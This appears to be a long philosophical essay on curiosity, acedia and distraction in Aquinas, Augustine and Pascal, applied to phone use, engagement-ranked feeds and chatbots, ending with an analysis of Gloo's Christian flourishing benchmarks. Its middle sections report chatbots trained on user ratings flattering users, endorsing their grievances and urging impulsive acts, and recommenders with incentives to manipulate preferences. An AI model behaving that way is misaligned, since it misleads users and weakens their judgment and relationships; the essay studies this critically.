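Aquinas works these observations into a theory in *Question 167. Curiosity*, a part of the *Summa*. He says that knowing the truth is good in itself, though it can have bad results, as when it makes someone vain. The vice lies in the desire for knowledge. Some people study in order to show off or to learn how to do wrong. Even without such a motive, a person's studies can go wrong in four ways:

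1. He neglects something he has a duty to study. Jerome complained about priests who put aside the gospels to read stage plays.
2. He learns from a source he should not use. Aquinas has in mind people who ask demons about the future.
3. He studies created things without relating what he learns to God.
4. He takes on questions that are beyond his ability, and so falls into error.

Aquinas treats curiosity of the senses separately. Looking at things is a fault if it distracts someone from a more useful thought or serves a bad purpose, as when a man pries into his neighbors' lives to disparage them. Watching a neighbor to learn from her good example is praiseworthy.

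The remedy is *studiositas*, the virtue of wanting knowledge in the right way. In *Question 166 Studiousness*, Aquinas makes it a part of temperance but gives it two tasks. It restrains people's natural desire to know things and gives them the determination to learn when they dislike the work. A student may need restraint to stop reading about shipwrecks at midnight, and determination to start on statistics the next morning.

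Aquinas considers restraint more essential than determination, because restraint governs the desire for knowledge itself, while determination only removes an obstacle. But the student might never have opened the twelfth article if statistics had been less work, so in her case determination seems to matter at least as much.

### The monk who cannot stay in his cell

In *Acedia*, Nault (2004) quotes Evagrius of Pontus, a fourth-century monk, describing another monk trying to read. He yawns, rubs his eyes and stares at the wall. He reads a little more, counts the pages, complains about the lettering, and finally puts his head on the book and falls asleep. He keeps looking at the window and jumps when the door squeaks, because he is hoping for visitors.

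John Cassian brought Evagrius's teaching to the Latin West. In *Institutes* (Book X), he adds that the monk's excuses for leaving his cell often sound like good deeds. The monk decides that he ought to visit the sick, or to help a devout woman whose family neglects her. He is sure that monks in distant monasteries are holier. Giving in brings relief for a while, but the next attack is worse because he has learned to run away. Cassian's remedy is to stay put and do manual work.

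In *Of Sloth*, Aquinas describes acedia as sorrow at something that ought to give joy, one's friendship with God. Because nobody can put up with what is painful for long, as Aristotle said, a monk with acedia avoids this good and looks for pleasure elsewhere. He might walk for miles to visit a stranger, so he is not simply lazy. Aquinas lists restlessness, talkativeness and curiosity among the results, so apparent curiosity may sometimes be a symptom of acedia.

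Busy people can therefore be slothful. Aquinas says that acedia, or sloth, breaks the commandment to keep the Sabbath, which requires the mind to rest in God, and a woman who answers email all Sunday may be breaking it. DeYoung (2011), in *Aquinas on the Vice of Sloth*, suggests that Aquinas's account can help identify spiritual troubles that people now mistake for diligence.

An unbeliever may recognize the pattern of acedia in a novelist who cleans the oven to avoid writing the book she cares about most, though it is hard to see how someone who does not believe in God could feel sorrow at God's friendship. Aquinas also allows for physical causes, saying that fasting monks suffer from acedia toward midday because they are hungry and hot. This suggests that some of them mainly needed food.

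### Pascal's hare

In the *Pensées*, notes for a defense of Christianity published after his death in 1662, Pascal writes that all human unhappiness comes from people's inability to stay quietly in a room. Hunters spend a whole day chasing a hare they would not have bought. A gambler would be miserable if you gave him his likely winnings every morning on condition that he did not play, but he would be bored if he played without stakes. He needs the excitement, and he must persuade himself that winning would make him happy.

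Pascal thinks such people are avoiding the thought of death and of their own weakness, for which nothing can console them once they look at it closely. A man who lost his only son a few months ago can forget his grief while his dogs chase a boar. Even a king would be wretched if he had time to think about himself, so his courtiers make sure he never has any. Pascal adds that people have an instinct, left over from a better state, that happiness lies in rest. They therefore tell themselves they will rest once they have what they are chasing, but when they get it they find rest unbearable.

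A follower of Aristotle would explain the hunter's preference for the chase over the hare differently. If happiness is an activity, people should prefer hunting to owning a dead hare, just as they prefer playing chess to having won. The hunter may just enjoy using his skill in the open air. Pascal's explanation is more convincing for the bereaved father, though he may not be doing anything wrong by forgetting his grief for an afternoon. Pascal himself doesn't fault people for seeking excitement merely as a diversion, only for believing that what they are chasing would make them truly happy.

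His claim about the quiet room is also too sweeping. Many people are unhappy because of debts or a toothache, and some sit alone contentedly.

### Three explanations for one evening

Suppose Nina picks up her phone at nine in the evening and is still looking at it at eleven. If curiosity keeps her there, she will stop when the posts get dull. If the cause is acedia, she may keep scrolling through dull posts to avoid something good that has become a burden, such as her prayers. Pascal's theory covers an evening when she has nothing to avoid and nothing interesting to look at, but still cannot bear to sit with the phone off.

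The remedies differ too. Aquinas says people should run from temptations that grow stronger the more they think about them, such as lust, but should resist acedia, because spiritual goods become more attractive the longer we think about them. If Nina is only curious, deleting an app may be enough. If she is avoiding her prayers, she will probably find another distraction, such as tidying a cupboard. Pascal would tell her to think first about herself, then about her maker and then about her purpose.

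### Feeds, autoplay and notifications

Religious writers have applied all three explanations to digital media. Littlejohn (2017), in *Addicted to Novelty*, distinguishes seven forms of vicious curiosity in earlier Christian writers. He argues that Augustine's distinction between the lust of the flesh and the lust of the eyes helps explain internet addiction, including addiction to pornography. This is plausible, because someone who wanted only pleasure would have little reason to leave a picture that pleased him and look for another. Littlejohn thinks people can value the technology while training themselves to resist its harmful tendencies.

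An endless feed suits the lust of the eyes, since there is always another post and software chooses it partly based on what the user has clicked. The priest Gavan Jennings (2026), in *St Thomas Aquinas and TikTok*, calls TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels "the great enemies of studiositas" and compares their users to Alypius. The comparison fits autoplay especially well. Alypius at least had to open his eyes, whereas autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer stops it.

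Notifications are more like the squeaking door, but Evagrius's monk had to wait for a visitor, while a phone can interrupt its owner dozens of times a day. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam*, a 2025 article on phones and distraction, cites an experiment in which 2.8-second interruptions led people to make more errors on a multi-step task. It also reports mixed findings on whether a phone distracts people just by being in the room.

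People sometimes check their phones without a notification. In CORDIS's *Digitally distracted*, the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg points out that the urge to check a phone often comes when people are not using it. He thinks they form checking habits because a phone gives them something new for almost no effort. In Aquinas's terms, the phone satisfies their desire to know while sparing them the work of learning.

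Luís Pinto de Sá, in First Things' *A Monastic Vice for the Internet Age*, compares the internet to a monastery with a vast library, where monks must have been tempted to drift from book to book. He follows Aquinas in tracing this kind of curiosity largely to acedia, and his modern example is wasting hours on Wikipedia to avoid a task. Cardinal Robert Sarah is closer to Pascal, who described a king needing a whole court to distract him from his thoughts, as Nina does with just her phone. Plough's *Saving Silence* (2017) quotes Sarah's view that people far from God get drunk on noise "so as to forget who" they are.

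Jennings's advice about the video apps is "just do not go there". This advice would not have kept Alypius from the games, because his friends dragged him there. Many people cannot easily stay away from their phones, because their employers, schools and families reach them there. Augustine blames Alypius for his overconfidence and says much less about the friends. Writers who treat distraction as a vice can similarly correct users and ignore designers. The demands of charity should apply to designers as well as users, since nobody who wanted what was good for Alypius would have taken him to the games.

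### What the experiments found

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 467 iPhone users. An app blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks, but they could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group began at once, and the other served as a comparison for two weeks before starting.

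In the group that went first in Castelo and colleagues' study, average screen time fell from 314 minutes a day to 161 during the block. Within two weeks of the block ending, it rose to 265, reversing about two-thirds of the reduction. During the block, people's mood and mental health improved, and they did better on a computer test of sustained attention. The gain in attention was about as large as the decline from ten years of aging.

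Some of the results sound stronger than they are. Castelo and colleagues reported that 91% of participants improved on at least one of three outcomes: well-being, mental health and attention. But if three unrelated scores each had an even chance of rising, 87.5% of people would improve on at least one by luck. The comparison between the groups is better evidence. The researchers also found a larger effect on symptoms of depression than antidepressants have on average. But drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, and there is no placebo for losing internet access on a phone. The participants knew the study was about phones, which may have affected their answers.

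According to McCombs School of Business' *To Be Happier, Take a Vacation … From Your Smartphone*, only 57% of participants installed the app and only a quarter stayed offline for the full two weeks. Pamela Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block for at least ten days had better attention and mental health before the trial. The people who most needed help may therefore have been least able to follow the treatment.

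Cutting down on smartphone use may work better than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial that randomly assigned people to give up their phones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both groups that changed their use improved, but four months later the benefits were stronger in the group that had only cut down. Aquinas would probably not have been surprised, since temperance means moderation. However, the participants reported their own phone use, and people are bad at estimating it.

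The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied self-control more directly in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid people to use social media less, and the reduction partly lasted after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is a habit. People also used it less when they could set their own limits in advance. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though the exact figure depends on their economic model. The experiment supports Augustine's observation that people keep doing what they would rather not do. It cannot settle whether people who are content with their use love the wrong things, because the economists judge each person's choices by that person's own preferences.

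None of these experiments tests the theology. Better attention can serve good or bad purposes, and nobody measured whether participants found more joy in God. Castelo and colleagues found that people without mobile internet spent more time exercising, being outdoors and seeing others in person, which may explain much of the benefit without reference to vice. Seeing friends is part of a good life for most people, though Cassian warned monks that visiting people could be a way of running from God. Whether an activity is an escape depends on what a person ought to be doing, and researchers cannot determine that from screen time.

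### Was curiosity a vice that held back science?

In Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*, monks die because they are too curious, while the friar who investigates has the spirit of the new science. The suspicion behind the novel has some basis in Augustine, who lists research into the secrets of nature with theater and magic. He complains that such researchers "desire nothing but to know".

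Curiosity's reputation improved as explorers succeeded. Church Life Journal's *Curiosity's Lure from Dante to Moby Dick* traces the change through the story of Ulysses. In the early fourteenth century, Dante had him desert his family to explore the ocean and drown in a storm sent by God. By 1581, when Torquato Tasso retold the story, Europeans had crossed the Atlantic, and Tasso blamed only the wind and tide.

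Pinto de Sá replies to Eco that Aquinas did not condemn observation or difficult subjects. Byrne (2021), in *Curiosity*, offers a more ambitious reply, drawing on Bernard Lonergan, a twentieth-century Jesuit who praised intellectual curiosity when it came from an unrestricted desire to know. Byrne argues that Augustine does not simply equate *curiositas* with that desire, and that Augustine endorses Lonergan's kind of curiosity through the virtue of *studiositas*.

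The reply works well for Aquinas, who calls the study of philosophy "lawful and commendable". Calling the desire to know causes a vice would also undermine his own eclipse argument. It works less well for Augustine's complaint in the *Confessions*, because the people he criticizes, who desire nothing but to know, sound very much like Lonergan's ideal inquirers.

An atheist who spends her life studying spiders is a problem for Aquinas. Her results may be true and useful, but he has to say that her work lacks its proper end because she never relates it to God. She has no reason to accept this, though she could still accept his other warnings, such as those against studying out of vanity or neglecting a duty in order to study. People can also restrict how knowledge is pursued without despising it. An ethics committee, for example, can forbid a dangerous experiment on children and still agree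 that the results would be worth having.

### Rest and play

Finnis counts play as a basic good, and a person who never relaxed would be neither happy nor very useful to others. Augustine's worry about watching the lizard can make innocent amusement look like a failure. Aquinas is more accepting of amusement. In the question after his discussion of curiosity, he says that the mind needs rest as the body does, and that play provides it. He retells a story in which some people were shocked to find John the Evangelist playing with his disciples. John asked a man with a bow whether he could keep shooting forever. The man said that the bow would break, and John replied that the mind would too if it never rested.

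Acedia also prevents rest, if Aquinas is right that it breaks the Sabbath. On his account, a tired man may watch silly videos on the bus home if they do not make him cruel or keep him from something he ought to do. But he has not rested much if he is still watching at midnight and feels worse than when he started.

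## AI systems that learn from clicks and ratings

When a tired man is still watching videos at midnight, software has picked most of them by predicting what would keep him watching, based partly on what he had watched before. Developers also train chatbots on users' ratings. Systems that learn from clicks and ratings can get better at giving people what they want, but happiness as Augustine defined it also requires wanting nothing wrongly, and clicks and ratings cannot show whether a person meets that requirement.

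### From one click to the next

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) describes four stages in choosing posts for a social media feed. The software first removes posts that break the platform's rules. It then narrows the rest, which may be millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. It scores each of these by how likely the user is to engage with it, based mostly on what similar users did with similar posts. Finally, it adjusts the order, for example so that one person's posts do not fill the screen. The user's behavior then becomes data for the next round.

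In Brown's simplified scoring formula, the software adds the probability of a like, three times the probability of a comment, ten times the probability of a share and four times the expected viewing time. It then subtracts penalties for things such as clickbait and fake accounts.

Suppose the software has two videos for Nina, who spent her evening on her phone. One shows strangers shouting at each other in a parking lot, and the other is an Italian lesson. Neither incurs a penalty, and viewing time is measured in minutes.

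| | Like | Comment | Share | Minutes | Engagement score | Does Nina want more like this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shouting match | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 7.4 | No |
| Italian lesson | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.7 | Yes |

The shouting match gets more engagement, but Nina says she prefers the lesson. If the platform ranks by engagement, she sees the shouting match, watches it, and gets more like it the next evening. After a few months she may have come to like such videos and say she wants them. Her clicks and her answers would then match, but partly because the software had changed what she wanted.

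*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) explains that a system trained to maximize long-term results has an incentive to manipulate users' preferences. Some researchers had proposed training systems to maximize only short-term results, but even those systems can shift preferences in undesirable ways.

Augustine would recognize Nina's problem with the shouting match, because in Milan he preferred one way of life and kept choosing another. He would probably trust her answers more than her clicks. But suppose a third video mocks a former colleague whom Nina hates. She watches it twice and sincerely says she would like more. Her clicks and her answers now both favor the video, and Augustine would think her worse off for getting what she wants. Neither signal shows whether someone wants Italian lessons to talk to a grandmother or to humiliate a sister.

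### What people keep when they choose for themselves

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two signals on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user they collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

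The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much the tweets typically vary.) Users liked the platform's choices very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18, so in politics, at least, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

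Milli and colleagues then ranked each user's tweets by that user's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the tweets the platform had chosen. But hostility fell mainly because users had screened out attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. This is consistent with Augustine's view that people who share a love can reinforce it in one another.

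Users had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and they might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if there had been more of them. The researchers also tried breaking ties according to whether a tweet was hostile, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers chose this standard themselves rather than drawing it from users' preferences.

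The audit covers a single moment, so it cannot show that ranking changes what people love. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on users' hostility toward political opponents over up to three months. Those experiments could not test whether ranking changes what people post, an effect that might matter more over several years.

### When users reward flattery

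Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which they score a model's replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, for which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28.

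Before the launch, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. It thought several changes had together weakened the main score that had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse. The case therefore does not show that ratings alone make a model flatter its users.

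OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It added that no single default personality could suit every preference among the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. That is true, but a model that did suit every preference would flatter the people who prefer flattery.

The problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models from several companies on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the writer that they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

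Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some got a flattering version and others did not. On a seven-point scale, the people who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologize or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated the chatbot's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In the version that *Science* published in 2026, the researchers reported three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

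These experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. In the live conversations, the researchers also could not know who had been at fault. Someone who apologizes for everything may need to hear that she did nothing wrong. But the ratings did not match the quality of the advice very well. A flattered person may be in much the same position as Daniel, whose friend despised him.

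Some evidence also suggests that flattery affects what people want later. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Talking over personal problems with a flattering chatbot made participants' interactions with people close to them feel more effortful and less satisfying. When participants could choose between chatbots, most chose the flattering one because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

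Some users notice when a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who no longer knew which of its replies to believe because it would agree with any position. Some lost confidence in their own work when they realized that the praise had been empty. Others valued the validation, and one user's mental health appears to have improved.

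Developers can also resist the pressure to win users' approval by building models that flatter them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) scored models from different developers for flattery and agreement, on scales from 1 to 9, and found no substantial trend toward greater sycophancy over time.

### What the Vatican objects to

*Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 note on AI from two Vatican departments, discusses such systems. It argues that technology reflects its makers' view of the human person, so people should judge that view as well as the purposes the technology serves. It quotes the French novelist Georges Bernanos, who was less afraid of machines than of people "accustomed from their childhood to desire only what machines can give". His fear is close to the worry about Nina's acquired taste.

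The note also warns that some people turn to AI for a fulfillment that they can find only in communion with God. It calls putting an artifact in God's place idolatry, and adds that people who do this are worshiping humanity. That charge seems too strong for a man who asks a chatbot whether to apologize to his brother. It better fits someone who treats a chatbot as wiser than any person when it mostly repeats his own opinions. An unbeliever can agree that this is foolish without believing that such a person would find fulfillment in God.

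Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labor. In paragraph 104 he draws attention to what AI systems measure and optimize. This is a good place to start, because a platform can change Nina's whole evening by giving more weight to shares and less to viewing time.

In paragraph 112 Leo objects to treating persons as projects to optimize. His objection applies to well-meaning designers too. If designers changed a platform's goal from holding Nina's attention to maximizing her Italian vocabulary, she would learn something, but they would still be managing her toward a target she had not set. A good teacher also has targets for her students, but she explains them and notices when a student needs something else.

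Leo invokes Augustine's two loves in paragraph 130, and a finding by Cheng and colleagues is relevant to them. The flattering chatbot was less likely than the other one to mention the second person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Such omissions make it easier to forget one's neighbor, though this is far from the love of self that Augustine said built the earthly city.

### Prediction and conversion

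Leo also contrasts prediction with conversion in paragraph 128. *Antiqua et Nova* makes the related point that software scoring people on their past behavior can deny them the chance to change. *Sanctification and the Ordo Extractionis* (Elden 2026) builds a theory on the contrast between prediction and conversion.

Elden uses the Latin phrase *ordo extractionis* ("order of extraction") for a process in which companies continuously collect traces of what people do, use them to estimate what people will probably engage with, and then show people more of it. Users thus meet a future that software has extrapolated from their past. Elden compares this process with Augustine's and Aquinas's accounts of how habits form. Sanctification, the process by which the Holy Spirit makes people holy, works differently because it can turn people toward an end that nobody could infer from their past behavior.

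In Elden's view, algorithms make an old process faster and more efficient, but they do not determine what anyone does, compete with God or amount to a new kind of evil. A church can even use them, such as in a Bible-reading plan that adapts to the reader's pace, as long as the software does not set the purpose of the reading.

Elden's main illustration, in which YouTube leads users step by step to more extreme political videos, is weaker than the theory. Milli and colleagues point out that later studies often found that people reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which means many of them may have been looking for such videos.

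Prediction can also help people change. Before his conversion, Augustine heard from a visitor about two officials who had given up their careers after reading a life of the monk Antony. The story moved him partly because the officials were somewhat like him. A recommender could, in principle, help Nina change by finding what changed people like her. Brown describes a journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting stories and songs about women who love women. The suggestions were based on prediction, but she learned something new about herself by thinking about them.

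The contrast between prediction and conversion is therefore a stronger objection to systems that reward people for staying as they are than to prediction itself. A believer will add that no amount of data could predict grace. An unbeliever can still agree that people sometimes change in ways one would not expect from their records, and that a feed should allow for this.

### Do preferences justify the feed?

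Some secular critics reach similar conclusions. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) examine the usual defense of recommender systems, that they estimate people's preferences and make people better off by satisfying them. They argue that researchers have no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and often rely on outdated economics. The defense depends on two doubtful inferences, from what a user clicks to what she prefers, and from what she prefers to what is good for her.

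Brown objects to the first step, inferring what people want from what they do. Suppose a man stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or found it eye-catching but a waste of time. He may not have watched it at all, because his wife was talking to him. The software records twelve seconds in every case. The economist Amartya Sen also argued in the 1970s that we cannot work out people's preferences just by observing their choices.

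The second step matters for AI more widely because a common approach models human behavior as an attempt to satisfy preferences and aims to make AI systems match those preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* calls this approach "preferentist". If satisfying a preference can leave someone worse off, a system could match Nina's preferences perfectly and still harm her.

Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions* recommends that designers consider another of Sen's ideas, people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. On this view, a good platform would enable Nina to learn Italian, keep up with friends or log off, whether or not she did any of these tonight. Aquinas could partly agree, but he holds that happiness is an activity, so a capability that Nina never uses would not make her happy.

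Khosrowi and Beck want researchers to develop a better theory of which preferences matter for welfare, and Brown offers one candidate. Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, he distinguishes first-order desires, such as Nina's desire to watch the shouting match, from second-order desires, which are about what desires she wants to have. If she wishes she were not drawn to such videos, a platform that keeps showing them frustrates her second-order desire. The platform could do better by asking her which desires she wants to have.

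This is a strong reply to Augustine's followers because it explains much of what they complain about without ranking anyone's loves. It even describes Augustine's own trouble in Milan. It also fits the study in which most people chose the flattering chatbot, because the researchers had first found that such chatbots do not provide what people say they want from AI.

Brown suggests that platforms could give users more control by surveying them, letting them choose feeds designed by outside organizations, or letting them tell a chatbot what they want to see. Many users ignore the controls they already have, though they do use some tools. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, 78% of participants set binding limits on their screen time and kept using them into the final weeks, without being paid to.

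Second-order desires do not help with the video about Nina's colleague. She hates him wholeheartedly and does not want to stop, so her first-order and second-order desires agree. Brown mentions Charles Taylor's view that authenticity is a moral ideal only if people's second-order desires relate to values they share with others. This condition might rule out Nina's hatred, but only by adding a standard that does not come from her. The feed could also have produced her second-order desires, if years of angry videos had convinced her that contempt is a sign of intelligence.

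### Who may correct Nina?

If Nina's desires are disordered, the platform might try to correct them by quietly hiding the videos about her colleague. It may be right that she would be better off without them, but the same power would let a Christian company hide arguments for atheism, or an atheist company hide invitations to Mass, and each could say it was improving its users' desires. Augustine's support for penalties against the Donatists shows how easily a sincere person can reason this way. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo raises a similar concern about only a few people choosing the values used in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values.

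A defender of correction can reply that no ranking is neutral. Even a feed that shows the newest posts first favors people who post often. OpenAI also overrode its users when it withdrew an update that many of them seemed to like, and it accepted responsibility for interpreting their feedback. On this view, a company that must use some standard besides users' approval may as well choose a good one.

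But some standards interfere with people much more than others. A chatbot that declines to flatter Nina leaves her free to ignore its advice, and if she asked whether she had treated her sister fairly, she asked for an honest answer. A company that hides videos from her because it thinks they are bad for her soul interferes more, especially if she never finds out. It can defend honesty to users of any religion or none, but it could defend hiding the videos only to people who share its view of the soul.

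Aquinas gives Christians their own reason for restraint. He did not think human law should aim at complete virtue, and he thought people become virtuous by choosing well. A platform could spare Nina an occasion for spite, as a friend could have spared Alypius a trip to the amphitheater, but it could not make her love her colleague. It could let her block videos about him and tell her plainly how it ranks the rest. If she never uses the control, a friend may still tell her that she has become cruel, and she can argue with the friend in a way she cannot argue with a change to her feed that she does not know about.

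## Testing AI against a Christian account of flourishing

Anyone judging whether a chatbot gives good advice needs some idea of what a good life is like. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, has published two benchmarks (tests for comparing AI models) that score replies by how well they support human flourishing. The first uses a broad standard meant for people of any religion or none, and the second uses a Christian one.

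### How the benchmarks work

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025) divides flourishing into seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. VanderWeele considered a religious community a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Gloo added faith anyway, citing surveys in which active churchgoers tended to flourish more. That evidence supports VanderWeele's view at least as well, since churchgoing could help people flourish without being part of flourishing.

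In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the original benchmark's 1,229 questions to 807 for the Christian version, after a panel of experts reviewed them. They then put the same 807 questions to models under both standards. About 43% of the questions have a correct answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as how to find a deeper sense of purpose.

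Other AI models grade the open-ended replies. For each dimension, the researchers instruct a judge model to act as an expert, such as a financial professional. In the Christian version, the judge acts as a Christian expert. It answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply considers long-term effects, and the answers add up to a score. Judges for the other dimensions also score any reply they find relevant, so advice about retirement savings can earn points for what it says about family.

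Skytland and colleagues based their idea of Christianity on the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share. They left out questions that the churches disagree on.

### Combining the scores

Gloo combines the scores on the seven dimensions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root. If there were only two dimensions, a model that scored 90 and 40 would have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60, the square root of 90 times 40. A model that scored 60 on both would also get 60.

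The example shows that strength in one dimension can compensate for weakness in another unless the weak score is zero, although Skytland and colleagues write that it "cannot compensate". With real scores, the penalty for imbalance is small. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 test, scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 in every other dimension. Its geometric mean was 72, and its ordinary average would have been 73.

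The geometric mean has one advantage over an ordinary average. When a stricter judge halved both knowledge ratings, Clara overtook Tom on the ordinary average, but Tom stays ahead on the geometric mean because halving the ratings lowers both totals by the same proportion. Someone still has to decide how much each good counts, though. Gloo weights all seven equally, so doubling a score for finances makes up for halving one for relationships. If these goods share no common unit, as Finnis holds, it is hard to see what could make that weighting correct.

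### What the models scored

In December 2025 Gloo tested 20 models. Every model scored lower under the Christian standard than under the general one, by between 10 and 22 points, and the average fell from 78 to 61.

| Dimension | Points lost | General standard | Christian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 31 | 79 | 48 |
| Happiness | 21 | 82 | 61 |
| Meaning | 19 | 74 | 55 |
| Finances | 16 | 83 | 67 |
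| Relationships | 11 | 84 | 73 |
| Character | 10 | 66 | 56 |
| Health | 5 | 80 | 75 |

Health scores fell least because Christian and secular advice about caring for the body is much the same. The models' answers on happiness covered managing emotions and personal fulfillment but included little about gratitude or joy amid suffering. Their budgeting advice was sound, but generosity rarely came up.

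Skytland and colleagues call this pattern, in which models avoid theological claims, prioritize personal autonomy and rely on therapeutic language, "Procedural Secularism". They do not think the models lack knowledge, since a model can write as a Christian when asked. But they did not test how far scores would rise if users asked for a Christian answer. The 17-point drop therefore describes how models respond to users who have not asked for a Christian answer.

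In June, Gloo (2026) reported results for 36 models. All of them again scored lower under the Christian standard, with an average drop of 30 points for faith and 6 for health. The gap had narrowed in every dimension except health, but Gloo warns that this may not be progress. Several new models had small gaps, some of the models with the widest gaps were no longer available, and the judge models may have changed. The trend is also hard to interpret because GPT-5.2's Christian score rose from 66 in December to 78 in June, while its general score barely moved. Gloo counts GPT-5.2 among the new models and does not discuss the jump.

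Gloo also has a stake in the results. In December it tested a version of the model DeepSeek-R1 to which it had added its own guardrails, and this was the only system that scored higher under the Christian standard than under the general one.

### Two replies about forgiveness

Skytland and colleagues give the example of a user struggling to forgive a close friend. One reply says that forgiveness can help the user heal, and suggests keeping a journal, seeing a therapist and taking time. It adds that letting go of resentment often benefits the forgiver more than the person forgiven. The other reply cites the Letter to the Ephesians, which tells Christians to forgive as God has forgiven them. It suggests prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor or counselor. Both replies say that forgiving someone does not require immediate reconciliation. The first scores better under the general standard, and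 the second under the Christian one.

Aquinas would partly agree with the Christian judge, because the first reply recommends forgiveness only for what it does for the user and ignores the friend's good. But the second reply says little about the friend either. A reply with no religious words would be closer to charity than a Bible verse followed by advice on feeling better if it pointed out that the friend is more than the worst thing she has done and asked whether the user can still want her life to go well.

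Such a reply might not score well. Skytland and colleagues say a reply can score highly without quoting scripture, but they count a lack of "theological grounding" as a failing even in replies that fit Christian values. They give the most weight to whether a reply matches the judge's definition of the dimension. GPT OSS 120B's scores on several faith questions rose from 0 in December to the 70s and 80s in June. Gloo says the model's new replies were warmer and "drew more directly on faith vocabulary". Training a model to raise this score might produce more Bible verses without better advice, much as training on users' approval can produce flattery.

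In another example, someone with a successful career feels persistently empty and says that nothing seems to matter. The Christian judge prefers the reply that quotes Augustine on the restless heart and recommends prayer, scripture and a pastor. The judge faults the other reply partly for treating a therapist as the main source of help. But the person's words could also describe depression, and even Aquinas traced some acedia to hunger and heat. An adviser who knows only two or three sentences about a person should suggest a doctor as well as a pastor.

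### What the scores leave out

If happiness is an activity, even the best reply can at most help someone toward it. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that only a long-term study could show whether people flourish by following a model's advice. Both benchmarks also test single replies, although people who ask about the meaning of life usually have more to say. Skytland and colleagues nevertheless call chatbots instruments of "digital catechesis", meaning that they gradually teach people what to value. Augustine's account of habit makes this plausible, but the researchers concede that they measured the replies and not their effects.

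Several of the definitions come from surveys in which people rate their own lives. Relationships count as good if the person is content with them, and happiness is how satisfied and happy the person feels. Daniel would have done well on both until he learned that his friend despised him. Part of the definition of character is "being able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later", which a miser can do as well as a saint. The Christian version keeps these definitions, but its judges also look for things such as repentance and self-giving love.

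The character questions with fixed answers come from an older test of what is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020", but a test of Christian character should not depend on American opinion in one year. One sample question in the original benchmark is about helping a friend escape from prison, as an angel does for Peter in the Acts of the Apostles. Gloo says it intends to improve these questions.

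Aquinas, for whom God is the last end, would object most to Gloo making faith only one of seven dimensions. A model that scored 100 on the other six and 10 on faith would get 72 overall, well above the average of 61. The faith judge scores replies about money and health, but those points go into the single faith score. In this respect the benchmark is closer to Grisez's list of basic goods than to Aquinas. It also has no separate dimension for work or leisure, both of which Pope Leo XIV counts as part of flourishing, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

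### Whose standard?

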